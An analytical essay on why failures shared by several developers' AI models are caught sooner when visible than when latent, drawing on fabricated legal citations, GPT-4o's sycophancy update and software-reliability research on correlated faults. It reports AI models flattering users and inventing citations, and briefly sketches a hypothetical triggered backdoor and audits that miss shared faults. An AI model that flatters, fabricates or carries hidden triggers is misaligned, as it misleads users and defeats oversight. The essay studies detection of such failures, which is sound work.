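# Why failures shared by many AI models are found sooner only when they show in behaviour

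## What makes a failure shared, visible or latent

A large language model is a program trained first to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then to follow instructions and hold a conversation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies build these models separately, yet their models often make the same mistakes. How long a shared mistake lasts depends heavily on whether readers can tell that the output is wrong. A case from the courts and one from a physics question are near opposite ends of this range.

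In 2023 P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a figure of 2,334 cases for late November 2026. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the database behind both figures. The problem also occurs with other models. In May 2026 a Louisiana judge fined a lawyer who had written a brief with Anthropic's Claude, after finding seven quotations that the brief misrepresented or that were not in the original rulings, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026).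 Even someone with no part in a lawsuit can expose an invented case by looking it up, and the non-profit Free Law Project offers a free tool for doing so.

The physics question comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science problems. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) tested four models from four developers on the set: Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5. One problem concerns the number of revolutions in a synchrocyclotron, a kind of particle accelerator. All four models answered 2500, but the answer key gives 3536. The two numbers differ by a factor of the square root of two, which fits Liu's diagnosis that the models set up the problem with the same faulty assumption. Arithmetic slips would have produced different wrong answers. Someone without the key who doubted one model's answer and checked it with the other three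 would have got the same number each time and stopped doubting it.

### Definitions

A shared failure is the same failure in models from several developers. Researchers also call this correlated or common-mode failure; *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses "common-mode failure" for pairs of language models that give the same wrong answer. An idiosyncratic failure is present in one model and absent from comparable models. A visible failure appears in ordinary outputs, and someone who sees the output can recognise it as wrong. A latent failure is present, but nobody notices it.

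| | Shared | Idiosyncratic |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible** | Invented legal citations from both ChatGPT and Claude | An arithmetic slip in one model's worked solution, where the other models get the sum right |
| **Latent** | The answer of 2500 revolutions from all four models | One model's mistranslation of a Pali passage, before anyone audits the translation |

The Pali example comes from *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), an audit of four models' English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. Of 150 passages with at least one major error, none had a major error from all four models. Few readers of the English could have spotted any of these errors. The audit judged only the outlying translations, 278 of the 600 that the models produced for those passages, so the rest may contain shared errors that it missed.

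Whether a failure is visible depends on who is reading and what they already know. A microscopist would probably notice that "vegetative electron microscopy" is meaningless, but authors, reviewers and editors let the phrase through, and by April 2025 it was in 22 papers. It seems to have arisen when a scan of papers from the 1950s ran two columns together, and again decades later through a mistranslation from Farsi, where the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) describes a test in which models completed snippets of the original papers. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, the older GPT-2 and BERT did not, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The publisher Elsevier at one point defended the term before correcting a paper. Retraction Watch (2025) records a single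 retraction, in 2024, for several concerns including nonstandard phrases. Automatic screening tools now flag the phrase, which makes it easy to see, but as Snoswell and colleagues point out, these tools don't catch nonsense that nobody has discovered yet.

Some visible failures are also easier to see than others. Hicks ranks AI's legal mistakes by what it takes to catch them. A lookup is enough to catch a case that does not exist, while a real case that does not support the point takes a careful reading. Catching a case that a later court has set aside takes a specialised database, and catching an argument that quietly concedes too much takes a lawyer who knows the client. All of these errors appear in ordinary outputs, but only the invented case is visible to nearly everyone.

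Latent failures can be divided into blind spots and dormant dispositions. A blind spot is an error in outputs that the models, and often the people checking them, take to be correct. The 2500 revolutions are an example. A dormant disposition is a tendency to behave badly only under a rare condition, called its trigger. For example, a model might write sound code for years but insert a security hole whenever a request mentions one particular company. There is no bad output for anyone to misjudge until a request names that company.

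Sharing affects blind spots and dormant dispositions differently. If one model has a blind spot, another developer's model will often contradict it, but that warning is lost when both models share the blind spot. Comparing models on ordinary inputs doesn't reveal a dormant disposition, shared or not, because the affected model behaves as well as the rest. Sharing removes a warning only on the trigger itself, where an unaffected model would have answered differently. It can also help detection, because if five developers' models have the disposition and the same trigger, more people are typing things that might set it off, and whoever sees the result may well recognise it as bad. Sharing therefore doesn't necessarily make every latent failure harder to find, and the concern is most serious for blind spots.

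### Why models from different developers fail alike

Models share failures partly because developers train them on much the same text. Snoswell and colleagues compared what they knew of different models' training data and named Common Crawl, an enormous collection of scraped web pages, as the most likely source of the microscopy phrase. Developers then use feedback from people or other models to train their models towards similar ideas of a good answer. *The One-Word Census* (2026) put questions with many equally valid answers to 105 models and found that the heavily post-trained assistants from the major laboratories conformed most. Giving the same valid answer as other models is not a mistake, so this is only indirect evidence of shared error. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) traces the convergence to an earlier stage, because under some prompts models without that later training already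 produced the same outputs. The two findings would fit together if feedback strengthens preferences that models have already learned from the text. Developers also train models on other models' outputs. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) warns that using several models as teachers may not bring the expected diversity, because their answers are already highly similar. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes the common practice of keeping a training example only when enough judge models agree on it, but an error that the judges share will easily pass this filter.

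Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 models and found that two models more often chose the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

Some coincidence of failure would remain even if developers shared nothing at all, and software engineers worked out why decades ago. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, set out the model of Eckhardt and Lee. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program from some development process fails on input x. Two teams who use the same process in perfect isolation will both produce programs that fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that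 both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the joint failure rate if failures were independent. The second is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that nine inputs in ten are easy, with θ = 0.01, and one in ten is hard, with θ = 0.5. The average failure rate is 0.059, so independent failures would coincide on about 0.35 per cent of inputs. The actual figure is 2.5 per cent, about seven times as high. Littlewood and Miller later showed that using different processes can reduce this correlation and even make it negative, but this helps little where developers use similar data and methods. Hard inputs explain why models fail on the same question, but to explain why four models give the same wrong number, one has to look at what they learned in common.

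### Four ways a failure comes to light

People find failures in AI models in four ways: a user reports a bad output, someone checks outputs against an independent standard, two models disagree, or someone searches for hidden faults.

The more models share a failure, the more people encounter it, and any of them can report it. But people can only report a failure they recognise, and even then much goes unrecorded. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) cautions that courts and lawyers probably miss many invented citations, that judges do not mention all those they spot, and that most decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings are hard to search. These gaps also make trends in reports ambiguous. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Robert reports that Charlotin attributes the decline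 largely to better models and tools. That may well be right, but a shift towards the subtler errors on Hicks's list would also lower the count.

An independent standard, which software testers call an oracle, is a way to tell right from wrong that does not rely on the models under comparison. It works almost as well when models share a failure, since a court record exposes an invented case even if ten models invent it. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, deliberately built such a standard. Her team made up an eye condition, bixonimania, and posted bogus papers about it in early 2024, one of which stated outright that it was invented. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing the condition as real and ChatGPT was telling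 users whether their symptoms matched it. Some scientists also cited the papers. Agreement among the three chatbots could not mislead the team, because they already knew the truth. In most fields nobody knows the answers beforehand, and it is tempting to let another model supply them. The standard is then no longer independent. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the reference model had given the same one.

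Disagreement between models can reveal a failure, but models that share the failure are less likely to disagree, and if they all give the same wrong answer, comparing them raises no warning. This point predates language models. Salako and Strigini observe that identical copies of a program may fail together with results that are "plausible, consistent and thus cannot be recognised as failures". Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* applies the argument to groups of AI agents that check one another's work, where a common failure can look just like sound agreement. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found signs of this across companies. In a check Ding calls exploratory, OpenAI and Anthropic models picked the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, at least for the two smaller of three Claude models.

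An alignment audit is a deliberate search of one model for hidden bad tendencies, through its behaviour or its internals. A shared failure can be easier or harder to find this way. An auditor who examines a model directly doesn't need a second model to disagree with it, and a failure found in one developer's model is a reason to look for the same failure elsewhere. But auditors who use a second model as a healthy comparison, or have an AI system read the outputs for them, are less likely to find a fault if that model or system shares it. The same concern applies to combining safety methods. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines how far seven alignment techniques fail under the same seven conditions, because an extra layer of protection adds little if it fails along with the others.

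### The claim and what would count against it

The claim is that somebody will notice a visible failure sooner, on average, when several developers' models share it than when only one developer's models have it, if it occurs equally often per use in both cases. Under the same condition, sharing helps much less with a latent failure, and can delay its discovery by removing the warning that comes from disagreement between models. The argument draws on software reliability and AI research and has no single author.

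Recognisable failures common to many models would count against the first half of the claim if they went unreported for as long as similar failures in single models. This could happen if users stop reporting what they have come to regard as normal for AI, or if the same answer from three chatbots persuades them that it must be right. The microscopy phrase may be such a failure. A specialist could have recognised it, but it got wide attention only in early 2025, although GPT-3 dates from 2020. Calling the phrase a blind spot would make it fit the claim, but that is fair only if one assigns the label before looking at how long detection took. Otherwise "visible" comes to mean "found quickly", and the first half is true by definition.

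Evidence that people find shared blind spots as quickly as those unique to one model would count against the second half of the claim. This result is likely if people find most blind spots using independent standards and hardly ever by comparing models, since sharing would then rule out a method that few people used. It would also count against the second half if shared dormant dispositions were regularly found sooner than those unique to one model because more users encountered the trigger.

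## Estimating how soon a visible shared failure will be noticed

A short calculation puts numbers on the first half of the claim, that people notice a visible failure sooner when several developers' models share it. Suppose that the models of N developers have the same failure, and that people use each developer's models n times a day. Let p be the chance that one use triggers the failure, and let r be the chance that whoever sees the result recognises it as wrong and reports it. On an average day the failure then occurs N × n × p times and people report it N × n × p × r times, so the expected wait for the first report is

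1/(N n p r) days.

For most failures nobody has measured p or r, so the round numbers below only illustrate the model. If n = 10 million, p = one in a million and r = one in a thousand, the failure occurs ten times a day with one developer. People report one instance in a thousand, so the expected wait is 100 days. With four developers the failure occurs 40 times a day and the expected wait is 25 days. The actual wait can differ a lot from these averages. If uses are independent, the chance that nobody has reported the failure by day t is e^(−Nnprt), which gives about a 5 per cent chance of waiting more than 300 days with one developer, or more than 75 days with four.

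So if people use all the developers' models equally, sharing shortens the wait by at most a factor of N. N is small because only a handful of companies have very large numbers of users, but p and r can vary by many orders of magnitude. The table keeps n at 10 million and varies p and r.

| Kind of failure | p | r | Wait, one developer | Wait, four developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 100 days | 25 days |
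| Common | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 hours | 36 minutes |
| Hard to recognise | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 274 years | 68 years |
| Rare but unmistakable | 1 in a billion | 1 | 100 days | 25 days |

The number of developers makes little practical difference in the second row, where somebody reports the failure on the first day anyway, or in the third, where nobody is likely to report it in time to help. It therefore makes sense to estimate p and r before worrying about N.

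Real developers also differ in size. If one company's models account for 70 per cent of all use, sharing a failure with every other company shortens its expected wait only from 100 days to 70. For a company with 1 per cent of the use, the wait becomes 100 times shorter, provided that it hears what other companies' users report. The wait also depends on how many reports a developer needs before it acts. Suppose that a developer investigates only after ten complaints about the same thing. In the example, one developer alone receives its tenth complaint after 1,000 days on average. Four developers who pool their complaints reach ten after an average of 250 days, but if each counts only its own, the first to reach ten does so after about 700.

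The last row of the table describes a failure with a rare trigger. Sharing speeds up its discovery just as much as in the first row, because more people are doing things that might trigger it. Faster discovery helps only if someone recognises the first instance and the harm it does is tolerable. On average there are 1/r instances up to and including the first one that anybody reports, and this number doesn't depend on N. In the first row it is 1,000 bad outputs, whether they come from one developer's models over 100 days or from four developers' models over 25 days. In the last row it is a single bad output. If that output is a security hole in an unreleased program, finding it in 25 days is better than finding it in 100, but if it does irreparable damage, sharing has only made the damage happen sooner. Until the developers fix the failure, four developers' models also keep producing it four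 times as often as one developer's.

The formula also assumes that people come across the trigger at random. If the trigger is a particular date, every affected model behaves well until that day, so more use beforehand won't reveal the failure any sooner.

### Fabricated citations

When ChatGPT was new, p was very high for invented references. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews. They searched for the works it cited and found that 55 per cent were fake. Suppose users asked for a reference in only one of every 10,000 uses. At 10 million uses a day, ChatGPT would still produce about 550 fake references a day. Even if people reported only one in a thousand of them, the first report would arrive within about two days.

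Courts took longer, because someone first had to file an invented case and someone else had to look for it. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) lists an appeal in Western Australia, *Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions*, that the court dismissed on 8 May 2023, a little over five months after ChatGPT's release. The court found that the authorities cited by the appellant, who had no lawyer, did not exist, and thought he might have had help from a program such as ChatGPT. The ruling in *Mata v. Avianca* followed on 22 June. The lawyers had cited at least six decisions that did not exist, and when their opponents and the judge questioned these, the lawyers supplied supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Asking ChatGPT again had produced more inventions, but anyone who looked for the cases in the law reports could tell that something was wrong. The judge fined the two lawyers and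 their firm $5,000.

The failure has affected tools from several developers, not only ChatGPT. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reviewed the 587 American entries involving lawyers that Charlotin's database held in October 2026. Only 117 of them name a tool. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, 14 mention Claude and 5 mention Google's Gemini, while roughly 30 to 40 name products made for lawyers. Because most entries don't name a tool, the counts can't show which one invents most. Tools that look up real documents before they answer also have the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17 to 33 per cent in such legal research systems.

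People noticed this failure quickly, and judges, lawyers and newspapers around the world soon knew of it. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, recalls that in 2023 he expected the publicity to stop lawyers from making the same mistake, an assumption he now calls naive. Hiltzik (2025), in *AI 'hallucinations' are a growing problem for the legal profession*, counted 99 cases in Charlotin's database two years after the first rulings. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) tracked the database's growth over the following months.

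| Date | Cases in the database | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | 99 | Hiltzik |
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | eDiscovery Today |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | eDiscovery Today |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | Robert |

Part of this growth may come from people looking harder. eDiscovery Today doubts this because better searching should also have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But the database contains only decisions in which a court discussed the problem, so no later search could find the invented cases that judges in 2023 missed or didn't mention.

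Charlotin's case count has continued to fall in 2026, while the Canadian count is still rising. Charlotin had logged 117 cases for the fourth quarter by 23 November, and he told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports figures from Courtready.ca, a separate database of Canadian decisions that mention a misuse of AI. The database had 8 decisions from 2024, 104 from 2025 and 146 from January to 24 September 2026.

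Models have improved a great deal. When Queen and Zou sent Walters and Wilder's prompts to recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented a citation, though some still do. But Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, cautions in UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones. Some users also fail to act on a warning. In the Louisiana case of May 2026, according to The Straits Times, a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in the first draft, but the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it.

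Scientific papers show how much r can differ for the same failure. In 2026, *The Lancet* published an audit of 2.47 million biomedical papers led by Topaz. His team counted a reference as fabricated if its title was missing from four large databases. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that the team found 4,046 such references in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. At the time of the audit, publishers had not responded to 98.4 per cent of the affected papers.

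The remaining 1.6 per cent is about the closest anyone has come to measuring r in this field, but it is a poor measure. Some readers may have noticed a fake reference and kept quiet, and others may have written to a journal that never answered. The total is also uncertain. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in preprints and published papers, and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 alone were hallucinated. This is more than thirty times the Lancet figure, from a similarly sized collection of papers. Yin also found that journals and preprint servers catch only a fraction of the errors.

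Courts and journals probably differ because the other side in a lawsuit gains something by checking a citation, while a peer reviewer gains very little. Topaz told CBS News that an AI tool had put a fake reference into one of his own papers, and that the reference got past several rounds of review before an editor caught it (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*).

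### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates. The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring early use and feedback, it could see that something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The problem was already a big story by then, and Willison (2025) wrote on 30 April that several journalists had contacted him about it.

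OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the users over the testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

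Users could like the update in the test and then expose it within three days because an A/B test measures averages, and a minority can recognise a fault without moving an average much. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in a thousand finds the flattery disturbing and complains, while most of the others slightly prefer it. A test with 10,000 users would then produce ten complaints and a higher average rating. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first post on the episode, reports that ChatGPT has 500 million weekly users. At the same rate, they would make half a million complaints. A company that wants to find failures should therefore look at individual complaints as well as averages.

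The likely cause of the update's behaviour is also relevant to r. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes rate more agreeable answers higher, so the company was training the model partly on the judgement of people who did not recognise the failure. It then relied on similar people again to test the result.

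This update came from a single developer, so N was 1, and the wait was still only about three days. With a large p, a huge number of users and a sufficient r, the failure did not need to be shared to be noticed quickly. The change was also sudden, so people who had used ChatGPT the week before could compare the two versions. They cannot do that with a level of flattery that has been there since they first used a chatbot.

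Sycophancy at that steadier level is a shared failure, and it has lasted much longer. Queen and Zou retested 50 published findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. They called a finding expired if the trend across the models showed that a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception had expired. For example, models now rarely abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. But one kind of sycophancy, praise that follows the user's preference, has become stronger since researchers first described it. The retest appeared as a blog post and has not been peer-reviewed.

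BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports a study by UNESCO and University College London that seems to contradict part of this. The study found that users can quickly talk popular models out of established scientific facts about the climate. Both results could be right. Queen and Zou warn that a finding can count as expired while the effect remains strong in some models, and a user who disputes climate science may put a different kind of pressure on a model than one who disputes the answer to a test question. Either way, some form of sycophancy was still present in several developers' models a year and a half after OpenAI withdrew its update.

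### Failures that come to look normal

The formula treats N and r as independent, but r may fall as N rises, because users stop reporting what they have come to regard as normal for AI. If the failure is pleasant, as flattery often is, users may even reward it. In the example, if r fell from one in 1,000 to one in 4,000, the expected wait for four developers would return to 100 days. If r fell further, the shared failure would take longer to notice than the unshared one.

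Some evidence on whether people get used to the faults of AI models seems at first to go against the objection. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models, and then pick the better one, declare a tie or vote that both are bad. The last option matters here because a flaw in both answers gives the visitor no reason to prefer either. The study looked only at pairs of models that had not changed, so changes in the models could not explain any trend in the votes. According to *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, an article about the study in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs rose by 1.71 percentage points a month in 1.2 million votes between May 2023 and August 2024. The average share was 17.1 per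 cent.

Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher in their first vote than newcomers had been a year earlier. Changes in the questions, the website or how it ran the models did not explain the trend. Voters still picked the stronger model of a pair about as often as before, so they had not become careless. They seem to have raised their standards.

That means voters became stricter, at least about overall quality. But the researchers' preferred explanation, that people judge an answer against what they are used to, is less reassuring for shared failures. Models improved quickly during those months and voters' expectations rose with them, but a flaw that every model kept would have remained part of what voters were used to. Voters could have become stricter about whatever was improving and more tolerant of whatever all the models still did, and a vote on the whole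 answer can't separate the two. A better test would track complaints about one flaw as it spread from one developer's models to others, and compare them with complaints about a flaw that stayed in one developer's models.

The best reply to the objection is that r need not depend on anyone's expectations if there is an independent standard. A search of the court records gives the same result however many invented citations the person searching has seen before. Queen and Zou's results fit this reply fairly well. The findings that expired were mostly failures that someone can check against a right answer, such as arithmetic, counting letters and inventing citations, while most of those that persisted or grew stronger concern preferences and judgement. This is only suggestive, because researchers had already noticed all 50 effects before the retest. It is therefore evidence of how quickly developers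 removed the effects, but little evidence of how quickly anyone found them. The findings about preferences may also have persisted because preferences are harder to train away.

The reply also needs a qualification, because r combines three chances: that somebody checks an output, that the check exposes the failure, and that the person then reports it. An independent standard brings the second close to one but doesn't change the others. In the biomedical papers, for example, any reviewer could have looked up a title in the databases that Topaz's team searched, yet most of the fake references remained in the literature with no response from a publisher. If people stop checking because they accept invented references as normal, r falls even when a perfect standard is available. Automatic checks would not depend on people's willingness to check, and Topaz and his colleagues call for journals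 to run them on references before publishing a paper.

Sycophancy is harder to check against an independent standard, but it can be done. A tester can show a model the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the verdicts. If the verdict is much kinder when the essay is the user's, the model is flattering them, whether or not they enjoy it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its pre-release checks. Such a test would probably have caught the April update, but someone first has to decide that the behaviour is worth testing for. For a failure nobody has named yet, r still depends on people who find an answer strange and say so, as some of OpenAI's testers did before the company overruled them.

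## Comparing models with one another, and the errors this misses

Comparing models can expose a failure that nobody has thought to test for. If a question has only one right answer and several models answer it differently, at least one of them is wrong, even if each reply looks plausible on its own. Software engineers used this method on ordinary programs long before language models existed, and they worked out which errors it misses.

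### The procedure and its four outcomes

Engineers call the method back-to-back testing. Several teams write programs to the same specification, and a tester runs them all on the same input, compares every pair of outputs, and looks for the cause of any difference. *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance* (Vouk and McAllister, 1990) describes searching every program for the cause, even if only one disagrees with the rest. If four programs out of five share a fault, a vote would reject the one correct answer, but an investigation may show that it is correct.

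The method doesn't require anyone to know the right answer beforehand, so a computer can run very large numbers of tests. Vouk and McAllister mention its use on Airbus software, on an Intel microprocessor and at the software company SAS Institute. It also once worked by accident, when a discrepancy between three accounting programs running in parallel was the first sign that a hacker had broken into a computer at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory.

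*Experiments in Fault Tolerant Software Reliability* (McAllister, Tai and Vouk, 1987), a report to NASA, includes a study that sorts the results of a comparison into four outcomes. Telling the outcomes apart requires knowing the right answer, which in the experiments came from a carefully checked reference program.

| | All outputs agree | Some outputs differ |
|---|---|---|
| **No program has failed** | Correct agreement | False warning |
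| **At least one program has failed** | No warning despite a failure | True warning |

Programs round numbers differently, so testers accept outputs that lie within some tolerance of each other. They still get false warnings, where two outputs are both correct but differ by more than the tolerance. If the right answer is 5.00 and the tolerance is 0.10, then 4.92 and 5.08 are both correct, but they are 0.16 apart and trigger a warning. Comparing language models produces many more false warnings, because two models can translate a sentence differently and both do it well.

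The most serious outcome is a failure that gives no warning. This happens when all the programs give the same wrong output, which they can do even if their faults differ. If the only possible outputs are yes and no, any two programs that are wrong on the same input will agree. Vouk and McAllister conclude that during development, other kinds of testing should always follow back-to-back testing, to look for the faults that remain.

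### Twenty programs for one navigation problem

In the summer of 1985, pairs of programmers at several American universities wrote 20 programs for a NASA experiment. Each program had to interpret readings from an aircraft's motion sensors and work out which sensors had failed. All the pairs worked from the same specification in English, which the organisers had not first tested by writing a program from it themselves.

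Another report titled *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* counts 61 distinct faults in the 20 programs. Only seven were what the researchers called similar faults, which made several programs fail on the same inputs. The most widespread of these affected 14 programs. Most of the seven were trivial, and proper testing of the individual programs would easily have caught them. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification.

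Vouk and McAllister's report includes a later analysis of the same programs, after more than 900,000 further test runs. In that analysis, under 20 per cent of faults occurred in more than one program, compared with under 12 per cent in the earlier one. The figures probably differ because the later analysis followed more testing, and because it is not always clear whether two closely related mistakes count as one fault.

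The later analysis also has examples of both kinds. Seven programs crashed in the rare case where every sensor had already failed, six of them because they tried to divide by zero. Anyone can see a crash, so a single test of that case would have exposed the error. Another error appeared in 15 programs, which left out certain values for a sensor that had failed before the calculation began. The analysis traces this to unclear wording and to programmers who did not know the field well. Someone who had read the specification in the same way would miss the error because the output would look complete to them.

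According to the count of 61 faults, comparing programs in pairs could have eliminated about 90 per cent of them. Comparing groups of five could have detected four of the seven similar faults. Larger groups help because even a widespread fault is rarely in every program in the group. If 14 of 20 programs have a fault, the chance that every program in a random group has it is 48 per cent for a pair (14/20 × 13/19) and only 13 per cent for a group of five.

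McAllister and colleagues also measured how much correlation between failures weakens the method. They ran groups of the programs, before full debugging, on 200 random inputs. For each group, they divided the average failure rate of a single program by the rate of failures still undetected after comparison.

| Group | Failure rate of one program | Reduction, comparing two | Reduction, comparing four |
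|---|---|---|---|
| Six programs, least correlated | 37.9% | 2.8 times | 52 times |
| Nine programs | 36.6% | 2.1 times | 9.7 times |
| Four programs, most correlated | 18.5% | 1.1 times | 3.1 times |

The failure rates are high partly because a run counted as a failure if any one of 52 values was off. The four programs in the last row failed half as often as the others, but comparing them helped much less.

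Identical wrong outputs did not always come from one shared fault. In one group of eight programs, all eight returned the same wrong value for whether the system was working, although no single fault was common to all of them. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, a separate analysis of the 20 programs, likewise found that conceptually unrelated errors can cause failures that coincide. The same wrong answer from several models is therefore not enough to conclude that they learned it from the same source, especially if there were few answers to choose from.

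The reference program also had a fault, which the experimenters found by inspecting code and outputs. An independent standard can contain errors as long as they differ from those in the programs tested against it, but it is still worth checking.

### Why separately built versions fail together

In the NASA experiment the specification explains some of the shared failures. But by Eckhardt and Lee's result from the first section, failures would coincide more often than chance even without a flawed specification, because some inputs are harder than others. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, also give the result in a form that shows how much one failure reveals about the next. With θ(x) again as the chance that a program fails on input x, the chance that a second program fails where the first has already failed is

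P(second fails | first failed) = E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ].

In the first section's example, θ was 0.01 on nine inputs in ten and 0.5 on the rest. The second program fails on 5.9 per cent of all inputs, but on 43 per cent of the inputs where the first program failed. The rate is higher because the first program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, not because one failure causes the other.

Littlewood and Miller extended this to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or different ways of testing. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and

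P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Suppose method B also fails half the time on a tenth of inputs and 1 per cent of the time on the rest, but its hard tenth is different from method A's. Both programs then fail on 0.11 per cent of inputs, compared with 0.35 per cent if failures were independent and 2.5 per cent if both teams used the same method. Popov and Littlewood think a negative covariance unlikely in practice, but even without one, different methods can do better than one method used twice.

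Nobody can measure θ(x) for every input, so these results explain why failures coincide without predicting how often they will. They also cover only failure on the same input. If two models both fail but give different answers, their disagreement is still a warning, so estimating how often there is no warning also requires knowing how often they give the same wrong answer.

### The shared-error floor

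Liu gives a formula for how often this happens. The shared-error floor is the fraction of questions on which all the models compared give one and the same wrong answer. Comparing those models cannot find these errors, however carefully people investigate the differences. The formula uses four quantities:

- M is the number of models.
- a is their average accuracy.
- ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two models, with 0 for independent errors.
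- s is the chance that a model, when it is wrong, gives the one wrong answer that also attracts the other models.

The floor is then

s^M × (1−a)k/k × ((1−a)k+1)/(k+1) × … × ((1−a)k+M−1)/(k+M−1), where k = 1/ρ − 1.

The first fraction equals 1−a, the chance that one model is wrong. Each later fraction is the chance that the next model is also wrong, given that all the earlier ones were. The factor s^M is the chance that they all choose the same wrong answer. Like Eckhardt and Lee, Liu assumes that some questions are harder than others. With two models and s = 1, the formula gives Eckhardt and Lee's result.

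As an example, suppose three models each have an accuracy of 0.8, and s = 0.5. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8 per cent of questions. They give the same wrong answer on an eighth of those, so the floor is 0.1 per cent. If ρ = 0.3, then k is about 2.33 and the three fractions are 0.20, 0.44 and 0.57, so all three models are wrong on 5 per cent of questions.

| Error correlation | s | Shared-error floor | Share of one model's errors that raise no warning |
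|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 5% | 25% |

Raising s from 0.5 to 1 increases the floor eightfold, a larger effect than the correlation has. Whether models give the same wrong answer therefore matters at least as much as whether they fail on the same questions.

Liu measured the floor on seven tests with the four models from the synchrocyclotron example.

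| Test | Questions | All four models agree on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 30 | 0% |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 30 | 0% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 500 | 0.4% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1,319 | 1.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 198 | 3.0% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 674 | 4.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge, multiple choice) | 1,000 | 14.3% |

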